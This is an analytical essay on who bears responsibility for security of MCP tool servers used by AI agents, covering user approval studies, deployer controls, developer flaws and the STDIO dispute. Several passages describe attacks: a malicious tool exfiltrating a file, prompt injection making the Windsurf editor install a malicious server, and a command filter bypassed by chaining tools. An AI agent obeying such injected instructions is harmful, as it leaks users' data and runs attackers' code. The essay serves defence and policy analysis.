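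Showing users more would help, but people approve things they shouldn't even when the request is clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email and travel tasks, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The requests described each action accurately and in plain language. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. For example, 12 of them let the assistant read private messages, and 12 let it read recent bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

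Yan's experiment had no attacker, and participants had nothing real at stake. Some probably liked the extra help, since 30 of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The experiment therefore measures how readily people accept plausible extra requests rather than how well they detect an attacker. But a competent attacker would make plausible requests too. For example, a malicious budgeting tool could request bank transactions with the same explanation.

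### Approval given once

In the weather example, a user could have read the full description at installation and still lost the file six weeks later. Hosts often request approval when the user first connects a server. Most clients do not request it again when a description changes, according to *Why MCP security is different*, a practitioner's blog post that cites Elastic Security Labs.

The way hosts start local servers adds to the problem. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common design as "configure once, run always". Once the user adds a server's launch command to the settings, the host starts that server every time without further confirmation. Users usually copy this command from the developer's instructions. If the command fetches the newest version at each start, they have in effect also approved any code the developer releases later.

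Users also extend their approvals to future commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing everything. 62% of users had used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures concern commands rather than MCP tools, but in both cases an approval given for one request also covers later requests that nobody has seen.

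In Yan's study, people who set rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who decided on every action. The 35 participants in this group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already working. When the assistant asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan compared whole designs, so it isn't clear which feature caused the difference between the groups. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so users' confidence in a permission system is weak evidence that it protects them.

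### Approval by habit

In Song and colleagues' interviews, nine of the 20 participants (45%) admitted that they neglected warnings and permission requests after the first few uses. Five habitually turned on automatic approval. One participant, who had found all four malicious servers, said that checking became troublesome after a couple of times, so they would "just approve everything by default". Being able to recognise attacks is of little use if the user no longer checks requests, and an assistant may call dozens of tools within minutes.

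*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in a larger sample. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate because it was self-reported. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using a faster tool.

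Users look less vigilant in records of actual use than in the survey. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything, although plans may give them more to disagree with.

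Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because it included a request that nobody should have approved. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

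Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check (covered in a later section), so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than they would on their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were supposed to be obvious. Yan's participants refused about 60% of the unrequested actions when they decided on each one. They saw only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third deserved refusal. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but people probably do better when requests are few, readable and often worth refusing.

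Experienced users still supervise AI agents, but they rely less on approving each action. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable way to catch an agent that edits the wrong file, but it wouldn't have caught the weather tool, because the user received a correct forecast and saw nothing go wrong.

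Even a very attentive user will probably miss a malicious request if they face enough of them. Suppose a user catches 90% of malicious requests, and each catch is independent. The chance of catching all ten out of ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so at least one gets through in about 65% of cases. The table shows the same calculation for other catch rates, including those from the two experiments.

| Share of malicious requests caught | At least one of 3 gets through | At least one of 10 gets through |
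|---|---|---|
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 60% (Yan's participants, roughly) | 78% | 99% |
| 90% | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 3% | 10% |

To keep the risk below 5% over ten requests, a user would have to catch about 99.5% of them. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a person who recognises a trick once will probably recognise it again. An attack that needs two approvals also gives the user two chances to stop it. The weather tool, for example, had to have a file read and then have its contents sent. A user who catches 90% of such requests would miss both only 1% of the time, but a user with the testers' catch rate would miss both 75% of the time. Reading a file may also not require approval, or may look harmless when it does. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions.

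### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

It is tempting to conclude that users are lazy. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argued against this view in a paper about passwords, fake websites and browser warnings. According to Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, users who reject security advice are usually making a sensible economic choice, because the advice costs them more than the attacks do. Advice is worth following only if

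ΔCost < Δp × H

where ΔCost is the extra effort, Δp the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim, and H the harm to a victim. This resembles Hand's formula from the previous section, with the user's own time as the cost of the precaution.

Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website steals a password. He estimated that it affected 0.37% of users a year and that each victim lost ten hours sorting out the damage. The expected loss was therefore about 2.2 minutes per user per year. A user who spent one minute a day checking web addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, 164 times the expected loss from phishing. Herley argues that experts overlook this because they think about the worst case and assign no value to users' time. He valued one hour from every American adult online at $2.6 billion.

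Permission prompts are hard to justify by the same reasoning. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer sees 50 prompts a day and needs ten seconds to read each one properly. Reading them all would take about 35 hours over 250 working days. If 1% of users would otherwise suffer a theft each year, and careful reading prevented nine thefts in ten, each theft would have to set its victim back more than 3,800 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, to justify the effort.

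One objection is that Herley's figures depend on who bears the loss. Banks reimbursed most victims of online fraud, and US rules limited a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reported the loss within two days. Nobody can reimburse a user for a leaked private file in the same way, and Song and colleagues note that losses from cryptocurrency tools can be permanent. Greater harm justifies more effort, but not necessarily at every prompt. With the same invented risk, spending five minutes checking each of ten new tools a year would be worthwhile if a theft took about 93 hours of the user's time and the checks worked equally well. Song and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the checks would work that well.

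Herley's argument is also weak because he trusts users to know their risks from experience. People who ignore a warning and suffer no harm learn that the warning doesn't matter much. But the victim of the weather tool may never find out about the theft, so a lack of bad experiences is poor evidence of safety. Reliable figures for how many people malicious tools harm each year would settle much of this argument, and Herley complained that such data was lacking for older attacks.

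In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested more directly whether people make rational security choices. They gave participants a simulated bank account, told them the risk of a break-in, and offered them a second login step as protection. More than half made the choice that was best for them financially, and they were more likely to do so when the risk was higher. This partly supports Herley, but many participants chose badly even when they were told the risk, and users of AI tools don't have that information.

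The most important objection for dividing responsibility is that a user's choices can harm other people. An employee who approves a request without reading it saves time, but if customers' records leak as a result, the customers bear much of the loss. The choice can therefore be rational for the employee and still be bad overall.

Herley accepted that much security advice has some benefit, and he did not encourage people to ignore it. He wanted experts to rank it by importance and withdraw what no longer helps. A decade later, *Quality and Inequity in Digital Security Education* (Redmiles, 2019) found that experts were still unable or unwilling to do this. Users faced hundreds of recommended behaviours, and the burden was worst for those with the fewest resources. In *When Security Doesn't Make Sense* (2011), the columnist David Platt blamed developers for giving instructions that they knew,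 or should have known, people wouldn't follow.

### What private users can reasonably do

A fair list of duties for private users should therefore be short and include only things they do occasionally, rather than at every tool call.

The most obvious precaution is to choose sources carefully. A user who wants to connect a payment service can look for the server on that company's own website instead of taking the first search result, because names are easy to fake. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a malicious server called "official-paypal-server". Users can't be expected to do much more, because they depend on the information registries provide. Trust labels are only as reliable as the checks behind them, yet at least 14 of Song and colleagues' 20 participants said that star ratings, verified icons and security assurances increased their trust.

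Limiting what is connected works even for someone who can't recognise an attack. Tool shadowing requires the malicious tool and its target to be in the same session, so disconnecting email or a cryptocurrency wallet before trying a new tool can protect them from it. Removing unused servers and restricting file access to one folder also limit the damage. These limits fit people's existing preferences. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 81% were more willing to grant access with clear boundaries, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

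Users should also report any harm they notice to the registry or the host's maker, because one report can lead to a tool being removed for everyone. But users can't have a duty to discover thefts that leave no visible trace.

The case for blaming users is stronger when they knowingly switch protections off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. Someone who does this on a computer full of private files has chosen to take a risk, unlike someone who misreads one prompt. But host makers share the blame if they interrupt people so often that bypassing permissions becomes the only practical way to work.

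### What deployers can be asked to do

Employers and other deployers have weaker excuses. They can inspect a tool once for everyone, and they often hold data that belong to customers who had no say in the choice of tool. Some also employ people with the relevant skill. However, the security specialists in Song and colleagues' study found only about half of the malicious servers. They did much better than the other participants, but not well enough for inspection to be the only safeguard.

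Deployers also have controls that make individual vigilance less important. Administrators of Claude Code can set the permission mode for a whole organisation and forbid certain actions even when an employee requests them. Garner Health applied one setting to all 550 of its employees. A deployer can keep a list of approved MCP servers, fix their versions, and review changes to a tool's description as it would changes to code, which is the main recommendation of *Why MCP security is different*. The same post estimates that a team already using containers needs only a few days to confine its servers and restrict their network access.

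Human review is still useful if deployers reserve it for a few important actions, because a reviewer who sees five requests a day is much more likely to read them than a developer who sees 50 in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer whose prototype sent sensitive actions to a human reviewer over Slack, because skipping permissions altogether posed too much security and legal risk for the company. Anthropic also says that its automatic check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

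Telling staff to read every prompt should not be enough to meet an employer's duty. Only 31% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so a policy that depends on extra care at work will probably fail. How much an employer must do should depend on its resources. A bank with a security department can examine servers and monitor their use. A ten-person company without one is closer to a private user, and can fairly be asked to keep a short list of approved tools, limit which data those tools can reach, and leave the host's protections switched on.

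## What third-party tool developers can and cannot be held to

A company that keeps a short list of approved tools still has to trust the people who wrote them. A developer can betray that trust deliberately, make a careless mistake, or act honestly and lose control of the account that publishes the tool. If the developer is dishonest, the practical response is to remove the tool and, if the police can identify the person, to prosecute. A careless developer needs to hear about the flaw and fix it. After an account takeover, the developer has to regain the account, withdraw the bad release and warn users, though it would have been better to prevent the takeover by protecting the account.

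Users often can't tell whether a tool's developer has turned dishonest or an intruder has tampered with the tool. In 2025, a tool server carrying the name of Postmark, an email delivery service, began copying its users' mail to an attacker. An update had made the server send a blind copy of every email it processed, according to *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026). A server can add such a copy after the host application has handed over the message, so neither the host nor the sender sees anything unusual. The result would have looked the same whether the developer or an intruder had published the update.

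### Flaws in public tool servers

Studies of public tool servers mostly measure carelessness, because they look for mistakes that an outsider could exploit. The simplest mistake is to leave a server open to everyone. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found candidate servers through search engines for internet-connected machines, and confirmed that 7,973 were live by sending each one an opening MCP message. About 41% of the live servers offered their tools without any login, 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth, a standard in which a login service grants an application limited access without giving it the user's password.

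Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, so the 41% figure is less serious than it sounds. But one company had mistakenly put its internal customer database online without a login, and anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. These servers aren't typical, because the researchers could test only those that let new applications register themselves automatically, and they had to leave out 316 behind strict company access controls. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the 119. The protocol's designers may share the blame for those flaws, since they recommended automatic registration in March 2025 and reduced it to a fallback that November.

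In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested how 414 live servers behaved in July 2026. Of these, 91.8% lacked OAuth, although some may have used a fixed key instead. Padilla found 68 reportable flaws, including one that let outsiders insert their own database commands. At most 16% of the servers had a reportable flaw, since some may have had more than one. Of the servers online in one round of measurement, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers skip security reviews, but it could also mean that many of the servers were temporary tests.

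The best recent evidence on flaws in the code itself comes from *Agent Smith in Action* (2026). Zha, Li and colleagues collected 10,121 servers between April and July 2025 and ran a scanner called SCAN-MCP on them, which reported 27,123 possible flaws. About a third of the reports (8,669) concerned injection flaws, where a server passes an outsider's text to something that runs it as a command. Another third (9,111) concerned broken access control, such as a tool that can reach far more files than it needs.

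These are shares of reports, and one bad server can produce many reports. To check the reports, the researchers took 150 from a sample of 100 servers and tried each reported attack in an isolated virtual machine, where 124 (83%) worked. That rate may not hold for all 27,123 reports, because the full collection averaged 2.7 reports per server and the sample only 1.5.

Evidence on leaked secrets is more limited. Okta's *Threat Research* found that the most common ways of authorising AI agents expose highly privileged secrets, but Okta sells identity software and has a commercial interest in the problem.

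Public records show little of this. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started from 119 entries in the CVE catalogue, the main public list of known software flaws, and had confirmed 24 as MCP flaws by February 2026. The lack of an entry for a tool server is very weak evidence that it is safe.

### What scanners can find

If a scanner could find these mistakes cheaply, it would be reasonable to expect every developer to run one. SCAN-MCP works in three stages:

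1. A language model finds the code behind each tool. The scanner checks the match against the source and extracts the relevant parts.
2. The model marks where outside input enters and where something dangerous could happen, such as running a command. It also judges whether one tool's output could feed another. Fixed rules then discard implausible combinations.
3. For each remaining candidate, the model writes a sample attack and states what effect it should have.

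The second stage matters because two harmless tools can be dangerous together. In one example, a server has a tool that runs commands but blocks any that contain a forbidden word such as "rm", which deletes files. Another tool on the same server writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to write a script that contains "rm", then run it with the first. The command itself doesn't contain the forbidden word, so the check doesn't catch it. Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 such attacks on nine of the 100 sampled servers. None of the 19 worked with the final tool alone.

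A clean result from SCAN-MCP doesn't prove that a server is safe. When the researchers switched off the filters that discard weak reports, they confirmed 44 more flaws but also got 325 more reports they couldn't confirm.

A developer looking for a ready-made scanner may come across *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Although its subtitle mentions automatic detection of vulnerabilities, the paper surveys attacks and defences and reports no scans of its own. Its conclusion calls the tool AIG, evidently short for AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent, where some of the paper's authors work. MCP-Guard, with a hyphen, is a different system. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, it first looks for known attack patterns, then uses a trained neural network to find subtler attacks, and passes uncertain cases to a language model.

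Zha and colleagues tested AI-Infra-Guard on their 100 servers and confirmed 70 of its 191 reports (37%). It often flagged ordinary error messages as leaks. But SCAN-MCP had missed 43 of those 70 flaws, so a developer would do better to run both tools. Someone then has to separate the real flaws from the false alarms, which takes time and some skill.

Scanners have done much worse against dishonest developers. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers and tested two scanners on them. Invariant Labs' mcp-scan detected four, and AI-Infra-Guard also had limited success. Both tools may have improved since then, but requiring scans is mainly useful for catching honest mistakes.

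### Checking that a token is for this server

One check deserves a closer look because it is easy to describe, the protocol requires it, and even Amazon's cloud company, AWS, got it wrong. Suppose that a company runs two tool servers, one for calendars and one for payroll, and that the same login service issues tokens for both. Chi, in *Audience-bound tokens, in one example*, uses a similar arrangement to explain the danger. A safe payroll request goes through these steps:

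1. The host application asks the login service for a token and names the payroll server as its destination.
2. The login service issues a signed token that states who issued it, when it expires, what it permits and which server it is for. This last entry is called the audience.
3. The payroll server checks the signature, which shows that the token is genuine and that nobody has altered it.
4. It checks that the issuer is the login service it trusts.
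5. It checks that the token hasn't expired.
6. It checks that the audience includes its own address. A small difference, such as a missing slash at the end, can make this check fail, according to Zuplo's *Token audience validation failed*.
7. It checks that the token's scope covers the requested action.
8. If the payroll server needs data from another service, it obtains a separate token for that service.

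Without step 6, the payroll server also accepts a token issued for the calendar server, because both servers use the same login service and the token's signature, issuer and expiry date are all correct. Anyone who obtains a calendar token, including a dishonest operator of the calendar server, could try it on the payroll server.

Step 8 prevents a related mistake called token passthrough, in which a server forwards the token it received to another service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) forbids this, partly because that service may rely on the token's audience to limit or monitor requests.

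AWS publishes the AWS API MCP Server, a free, open-source tool server that lets an AI assistant run commands in a customer's cloud account. On 27 October 2026, AWS (2026) confirmed that versions from 1.3.0 up to but not including 1.6.0 checked a token's signature, issuer and expiry date but not which application it was for. Someone with a token for a different application in the same organisation could therefore access the server and do anything the server's own AWS credentials permitted.

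The flaw affected only operators who chose to run the server over HTTP with OAuth, which is not the default. According to vuln.today's *Aws Api Mcp Server*, to fix it they must install version 1.6.0 and also specify which audience or application to expect.

Yuval Elbar of the security company Alt Security reported the flaw. In an interview for *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), the company's co-founder Noa Hen attributed the flaws it had found in several tools mainly to developers' implementations, not to the protocol itself. That seems right in this case, because the specification has required servers to check the audience since June 2025, as Zhou and colleagues' history of it shows.

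Step 6 also depends on the login service doing step 2 properly. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (March 2026) described a flaw in FastMCP, a software kit for building tool servers. FastMCP issued the token for a general address instead of the server the application had named, so several servers could accept the same token even if each checked the audience.

### When an update is not enough

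Most developers leave the token check to a software development kit (SDK), a package of ready-made code for communicating through MCP. On 20 October 2026, the maintainers of the official SDK for the TypeScript programming language published five security advisories. As KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) explains, three of the flaws remain until developers also change their own code or settings.

| Flaw | Severity | Does the update fix it? |
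|---|---|---|
| One client can receive another client's answers | High | No, the developer must stop clients sharing a connection |
| The server accepts tokens meant for other services | Medium | No, the developer must switch on the audience check |
| A single request can exhaust the server's memory | High | No, the developer must set a limit |
| A client can forward keys and request contents to another website | Medium | Yes |
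| Experimental tasks are not tied to a session | High | Yes |

The first flaw arises because each client numbers its requests from zero, so two clients will both send a request numbered 0. If they share one connection object on the server, the kit could deliver the first client's answer to the second. That answer might contain customer data or internal documents. Until the fix, the official example code for four add-on packages shared a connection object in this way, so a developer who followed it probably copied the flaw.

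It is hard to call that developer careless for the original mistake. That changes after 20 October, because the maintainers have corrected the examples and published the fix. A developer who runs a server for other people and leaves it unchanged for months is responsible for what happens next, provided the warning reached them.

The new audience check is off by default, although the specification has required it for more than a year. Developers who want it have to make two changes together, and if they make only the first, the server rejects every request. The maintainers may have feared that switching the check on for everyone would break working servers. However, they accepted that risk when they fixed the first flaw. The updated kit prevents clients from sharing a connection, so an affected server stops working until the developer rewrites it. This is inconvenient, but it alerts the developer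 to the problem, whereas nothing alerts them to a missing audience check.

These flaws do not affect servers that use only the STDIO transport. The next section covers a separate dispute about that transport.

### The duties that follow

These cases support a fairly short list of duties, beginning with the token checks above. Developers should also request the smallest scope that lets the tool work. A safeguard inside the tool is a poor substitute for limited permissions, as AWS's tool server for MySQL databases shows. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) disclosed that comments inside a database command could bypass the server's read-only mode. AWS described that mode as a best-effort safeguard and the database account's permissions as the effective boundary. The developer should therefore explain how to set up a restricted account, and the deployer should use one.

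Input validation means checking what a request would do as well as which words it contains. The example with the forbidden word "rm" shows that developers must test their own tools in combination, but they can't be expected to test them with every other developer's tool that a user might connect. They can't control how a model interprets a description or what an outside website returns. Tool shadowing between servers is therefore mostly a problem for host makers.

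Signed releases help after an account takeover if the developer keeps the signing key where the intruder can't reach it. They don't protect against a dishonest developer, who can sign a malicious version. Wang and colleagues point out that current MCP implementations don't require signed versions or verify where an update came from. Until hosts or registries check signatures, signing releases protects few users.

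Developers should also announce any change in what a tool does, reads or sends. Malicious developers won't, but if honest ones do so consistently, an unannounced change becomes a good reason to block an update. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal that would automate part of this, with signed tool definitions and a new approval check whenever the version changes.

Finally, every developer should provide a way to report flaws privately. An email address is enough, yet Padilla found no standard reporting channel for MCP servers. Reports are useful only if someone acts on them. Alt Security told Matthews that many of the dozens of flaws it had reported privately were still unfixed. Zha and colleagues reported a flaw in a widely used browser tool and were initially told it was out of scope, but the same behaviour was later patched.

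### Unpaid developers

One objection to imposing strict duties on these developers is that many are volunteers. Padilla describes a "long tail of single-author packages" with little security review. Open-source licences usually disclaim all warranty, and the widely used MIT licence, for example, offers software "as is". Someone who shares a weekend project has made no promise to anyone, and strict duties might lead them to stop sharing.

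This is a good argument against making volunteers pay for losses or meet deadlines, and it grows stronger as finding flaws becomes faster than fixing them. Elbar said an AI-assisted search took his team three days, and someone with a full-time job can't keep up with that.

The argument doesn't excuse volunteers from cheap precautions, such as a second login step on the publishing account. A disclaimer only concerns who pays. It is also an arrangement with the person who installs the tool, while the customer whose records leak never agreed to it. And a free tool isn't necessarily a volunteer's work. The AWS server costs nothing, but it helps people use a service that AWS sells, so AWS can fairly carry every duty on the list. (The law also distinguishes between hobbyists and businesses, as a later section explains.)

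If volunteers can't do more, the companies that profit from a large supply of tools have to provide safe defaults and pay for maintenance. In the TypeScript case, KIberblick advises developers who run their own servers to set aside an hour for the five advisories. Zha and colleagues found TypeScript in 5,771 of the servers they studied. If 1,000 of those needed the changes, their developers would spend about 1,000 hours in total, and some would never hear of the problem. A safer default in the kit would take its maintainers far less time and reach everyone who updates.

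Defaults have limits, though, because the kit's maintainers don't know each server's address or the largest request a tool legitimately needs. They can prevent the server from starting until the developer supplies those values, but no kit can stop a developer from offering a tool that writes files alongside one that runs commands.

Funding doesn't prevent mistakes either. Vuln.today lists four flaws in the AWS API MCP Server during 2026. One of them, described in AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026), let a server that had failed to load its security policy keep running without checking it. All four flaws have patches, though. Paid staff probably make many of the same mistakes as volunteers, and the main advantage of funding is that someone is available to respond to a report.

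Host makers and model platforms are the natural source of that funding because each additional tool makes their products more useful. A shared fund would keep them from waiting for each other to pay, and the foundation that now holds MCP could run one.

Volunteer developers must also be free to stop maintaining a tool. When they do, it is fair to ask them to mark it as unmaintained and not to hand the publishing account to a stranger, whose first update would reach everyone who trusted the previous owner.

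## What protocol designers should guarantee

MCP's designers, who write the specification and maintain the official SDKs, are responsible for setting safe defaults. An SDK's defaults have more influence than the specification, which many developers ignore. Developers get the defaults without doing anything, so unsafe defaults spread just as easily as safe ones.

### What a protocol can enforce

A protocol can enforce a rule only if one program can check whether another has followed it. For example, a server can reject a token meant for a different server or a request that lacks a required field. It can't check whether the host asked the user before sending a tool call, because the call looks the same either way. Adding a "user approved this" field wouldn't help, since a careless host could fill it in automatically.

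The NSA quotes MCP's documentation: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". One of those principles is that hosts must get the user's explicit consent before calling a tool. Most of the 41 open-source hosts in the study described earlier have no approval step by default, yet they can still connect to servers.

Specifications use MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that implementers may depart from with good reason. Under the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a host that lets users add a local server with one click MUST show the exact command it will run, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. It SHOULD also run the server in a sandbox.

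Evidence on user vigilance suggests the sandbox is the more important of the two, because it limits damage even when the user clicks "allow". But it is harder to require, because operating systems provide different sandboxes and some tools need broad access to be useful.

### The NSA's criticism

The NSA published its guidance on MCP in May 2026, when the November 2025 specification was current. It called the protocol's design "flexible and underspecified" and made four main complaints:

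- Access control: the protocol doesn't define how to link a session to an identified user, and has no standard way to communicate what each user's role permits.
- Changes after approval: a server that users already trust can often gain new capabilities or reach new data without anyone approving the change.
- Tokens: authorisation is optional, and the core specification doesn't require servers to manage how tokens expire, renew or get revoked. A stolen token may therefore keep working.
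- Logs: the specification gives only basic guidance, and many implementations keep no logs or very sparse ones.

Better protocol rules would solve only some of these security problems. A compulsory login makes little sense for a public weather server that holds no private data. The specification could define what a log entry must contain, but it couldn't make anyone keep the logs.

The complaint that tool descriptions can change after approval is the strongest, because a protocol could address it by giving each version its own identifier for hosts to compare. The NSA also warns that a malicious tool with the same name as a trusted one can replace it, since hosts often can't specify a unique tool. Separate host makers can't easily solve that problem without a shared naming rule.

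### The STDIO dispute

With the STDIO transport, a host starts a tool server as a program on the same machine. The host gives the SDK a command, which the SDK passes to the operating system without checking what it does. If the program isn't a tool server, the SDK reports an error, but only after the program has run. This is harmless if the developer wrote the command, but a stranger who can supply the command can run any program on that machine.

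OX Security, which sells software security products, found many applications that allowed this. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, the researchers started with GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users supply the command for a custom tool server. They first blamed a package from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, but that package only passed the command to the official MCP SDK. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes how FastMCP inherits the same behavior.

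OX says it began raising the issue in November 2025, according to Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026). The flyingpenguin blog post *Ox Security Report*, which quotes OX's full report, dates OX's contact with Anthropic to 7 January 2026. Both dates can be right if OX told other projects first. OX published its findings in April, after more than 30 disclosures. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* lists ten affected products, three of them with patches.

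OX ran commands on six live services with paying customers, so the danger was real. OX's headline numbers are less reliable. The figure of up to 200,000 exposed servers is a security vendor's estimate, about 27 times the 7,374 vulnerable public servers OX reported finding. The figure of over 150 million downloads seems to combine 73 million for the official Python SDK with 79 million for two projects that depend on it, so some installations are probably counted twice. Automated systems also often download the same package repeatedly.

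The affected products also have different problems:

- Some web applications accept a start command from a visitor. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, on the public internet, and anyone could send them a command without logging in. Letta AI's website didn't offer STDIO as an option, but its server accepted it when the researchers altered a request.
- In some coding editors, the AI can edit the settings file that lists the tool servers. OX used prompt injection to make the editor Windsurf add a malicious server, which then started without further action by the user.
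- Some registries list malicious servers that users then install themselves. (OX's test of registries comes up in the next section.)

### What Anthropic said on the record

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's position comes from OX. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reported that "expected" was the only word Anthropic had put on the record. Anthropic had issued no public statement of its own and did not reply to VentureBeat's questions.

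| Position | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The behaviour is "expected" | Anthropic's reply to OX; on the record, according to VentureBeat |
| The design is "a secure default" | A reply from Anthropic quoted in OX's report, as flyingpenguin reproduces it |
| It isn't a valid vulnerability, because the user can approve or deny the file change | A statement from Anthropic to OX, as ITPro reports it |
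| Checking the input is the developer's responsibility | OX's description of Anthropic's view |
| The STDIO transport "is not a sandbox" | The MCP project's own security policy |

The statement about a file change seems to apply to the coding-editor case, where a user may get to approve a new entry in the settings file, but it doesn't apply to the LangFlow case, where a stranger sends the command and the owner sees nothing. Even for editors, whether it applies depends on the host. OX says that Windsurf changed the file without showing the user what would change.

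After OX's first report, Anthropic also updated a security document to advise caution with STDIO, according to both ITPro and flyingpenguin.

### The case for and against changing the SDK

The designers' best argument is that starting a chosen local program is the whole purpose of STDIO. Ordinary programming languages have functions that do the same thing, and nobody expects those functions to check whether a program is safe. The SDK also can't check whether a program is a tool server before starting it, because the only way to tell is to see whether it answers MCP messages.

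Restricting the command wouldn't stop a malicious server either. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains that such a server can already execute any code because the user has chosen to run it. A developer commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* similarly argued that if the SDK allowed only a few start commands, an attacker could move the malicious code into the server.

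The best argument against the designers is that thousands of developers now have to solve the same problem separately, and many of them aren't security specialists. If 1,000 projects each wrote their own filter and 90% got it right, for example, 100 projects would still be vulnerable.

Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, shows how hard the problem is. Its developers knew about the risk, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. OX got around the filter in one step, because one of the allowed programs had an option for running other commands.

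The replies that OX received also show how a chain of suppliers can leave no one taking responsibility. LangChain said application authors must check untrusted input. FastMCP said it was following the MCP specification. Cursor said users must approve any change to the settings file. According to *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the vendors' main defence was that a universal standard has to be flexible. A developer at the end of this chain may never learn of the risk, because the SDK gives no warning.

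OX proposed four changes:

1. The SDK would run only commands declared in advance in a manifest (a fixed list), instead of any text it receives.
2. It would block high-risk programs by default.
3. Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using commands that can vary.
4. Registries would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

The Flowise case is evidence against blocking programs by name, since a filter in the official SDK could have the same weakness. A manifest is better if it fixes the whole command, including its options. The problem with the "dangerous mode" is that the SDK receives only the finished text of a command, which doesn't show whether the developer wrote it or a stranger typed it. The SDK would have to require every developer to specify the setting, or provide a separate function for fixed commands.

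OX's claim that a fix at the root would have instantly protected millions of users is probably too optimistic. A coding editor is partly meant to run servers its users choose, so its maker would switch the dangerous mode on, and the Windsurf attack would still work. The change would mainly help web applications like Letta AI, whose developers may not have realised that they were accepting STDIO commands.

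"Vulnerability" is therefore a poor word for the transport itself, but the designers could still have made it harder to make a serious mistake. Doing so would break some applications and require a few lines of new code in each. The maintainers of the TypeScript SDK accepted similar disruption when they blocked shared connections.

### How the security rules changed

MCP's designers have added security rules in almost every revision. In March 2025, they added an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1, according to the changelog entry linked in IntuitionLabs (2026). In June 2025, they added the audience check and the ban on token passthrough. In November 2025, they demoted automatic registration to a fallback and formalised the project's governance.

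Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several stricter login rules in the revision of 28 July 2026, the largest so far. One addresses the mix-up attack, which is possible because a host deals with many login services. An attacker who controls one of these services tries to make the host send that service a login code that an honest service issued. Hosts must now check the issuer's name if the response contains one, but login services are only advised to include it. If an honest service leaves the name out, the rule doesn't protect its users.

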